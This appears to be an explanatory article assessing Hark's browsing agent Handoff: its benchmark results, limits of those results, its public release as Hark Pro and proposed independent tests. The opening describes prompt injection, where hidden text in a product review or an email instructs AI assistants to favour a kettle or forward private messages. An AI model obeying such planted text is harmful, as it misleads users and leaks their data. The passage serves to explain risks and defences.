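For example, a user might ask an agent to find a well-reviewed kettle. One of the reviews might contain text too pale for a person to notice, instructing AI assistants to choose that kettle and ignore the others. An agent that obeys it returns a bad recommendation. If the agent is also connected to the user's email, an attacker could use hidden text to try to make it forward private messages. Handoff reads a page's structure as well as its appearance, so text invisible on the screen could still reach the model.

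To protect an agent, developers can train the model to ignore instructions from web pages, scan pages for suspicious text, limit what the agent can access, and require confirmation before risky actions. Confirmation works better against unwanted purchases than against leaks, because an agent can give away information by typing it into an ordinary search box.

An average success rate is the wrong measure for the risk of planted instructions. Unlike ordinary mistakes, attacks are deliberate, and an attacker can try different wordings until one works and then use it on everyone. An instruction that succeeds on only 1% of visits would still affect about 100 people if 10,000 of them sent agents to the page. Online-Mind2Web has no planted attacks, and Rabanser and colleagues deliberately left attacks out of their study, so neither measures how well an agent resists them.

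The risk grows with the number of places an agent reads from. According to Wong, Hark's app also looks through a user's connected email and other services to suggest actions, such as approving a colleague's request or paying for something. Anyone can email a user, so an attacker wouldn't have to wait for the agent to visit a page containing the attack.

### Why the score still counts for a lot

Despite these gaps, a score of 97.7% on this benchmark is better evidence than most companies offer for an AI product. They usually offer a video of one successful task, or results from a test they wrote and graded themselves.

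Live websites pose many difficulties that a laboratory test would leave out. During the 300 tasks, Handoff had to handle cookie notices, slow pages, odd menus and recent changes to the sites. It could not use Google as a shortcut, and people judged its recordings against strict rules.

The improvement since 2025 would also be obvious to a user. In 40 tasks like those in the benchmark, Operator would have failed about 16, and Handoff would fail about one. At Handoff's rate, delegating a search and glancing at the result is a sensible way to save effort, whereas Operator's users had to expect trouble on any given day.

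The Princeton findings don't contradict this. They cover other models and other kinds of task, and the best accuracy in the tracker was 80.0%, so every agent there failed far more often than Handoff did, which left more room for inconsistency. It would be wrong to assume either that Handoff shares all of those agents' weaknesses or that its high score means it has overcome them.

The score is strong evidence that Handoff usually succeeds at finding, filtering and comparing things on popular websites. The evidence is weaker the closer a task comes to an unattended purchase in someone's own account.

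### Handoff since its public release

Hark had promised a public release for the summer. It came on 6 October 2026 as Hark Pro, an assistant for the web, iPhone and Android that uses Handoff to operate websites. Hark Pro is free, with paid plans at $20 a month for twice the usage and $100 a month for ten times. A Mac version was available by 30 October.

People outside the company could now test it, but the early coverage includes little testing. Wong saw Chowdhury's demonstration on a video call and had not yet connected his own account. Hark also advertises that the assistant will buy a cinema ticket, find nearby parking, offer to reserve a space and send the entry code at the right moment. Wong called this ambitious and could not confirm that it works.

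Caplan (2026), in *How I'm Using AI Agents*, gives a more encouraging account. He is testing a dozen agents to compare their reliability, features and design. He names Hark among the ones he likes, but he relies on a rival, Thine. In one week, his agents booked Amtrak tickets and found an important contract he had overlooked. He credits these successes to his agents as a group, so they aren't evidence for Handoff in particular.

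In *Hark's free AI assistant arrives on Mac*, Vargas (2026) advises looking more closely at the account permissions and at regional limits on the assistant's memory. According to Wong, Hark says that it will not sell users' data or share it with advertisers, and that users can delete it at any time. Those promises don't cover mistakes the agent might make while signed in.

As of early December 2026, no independent test with a published success rate for the released product was known. Even a small test would be useful. Testers could give Handoff 50 everyday tasks on their own accounts and run each one five times, stopping at the payment page where necessary. They would record the successes, the time taken, any unrequested changes and whether the agent reported its failures. That would be enough to estimate pass^5 and detect common side effects, though not rare ones.

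Hark could publish some of this without running a new test, because its records should already include how often users cancel an order at the confirmation step, how often they take over mid-task, and which websites block the agent.
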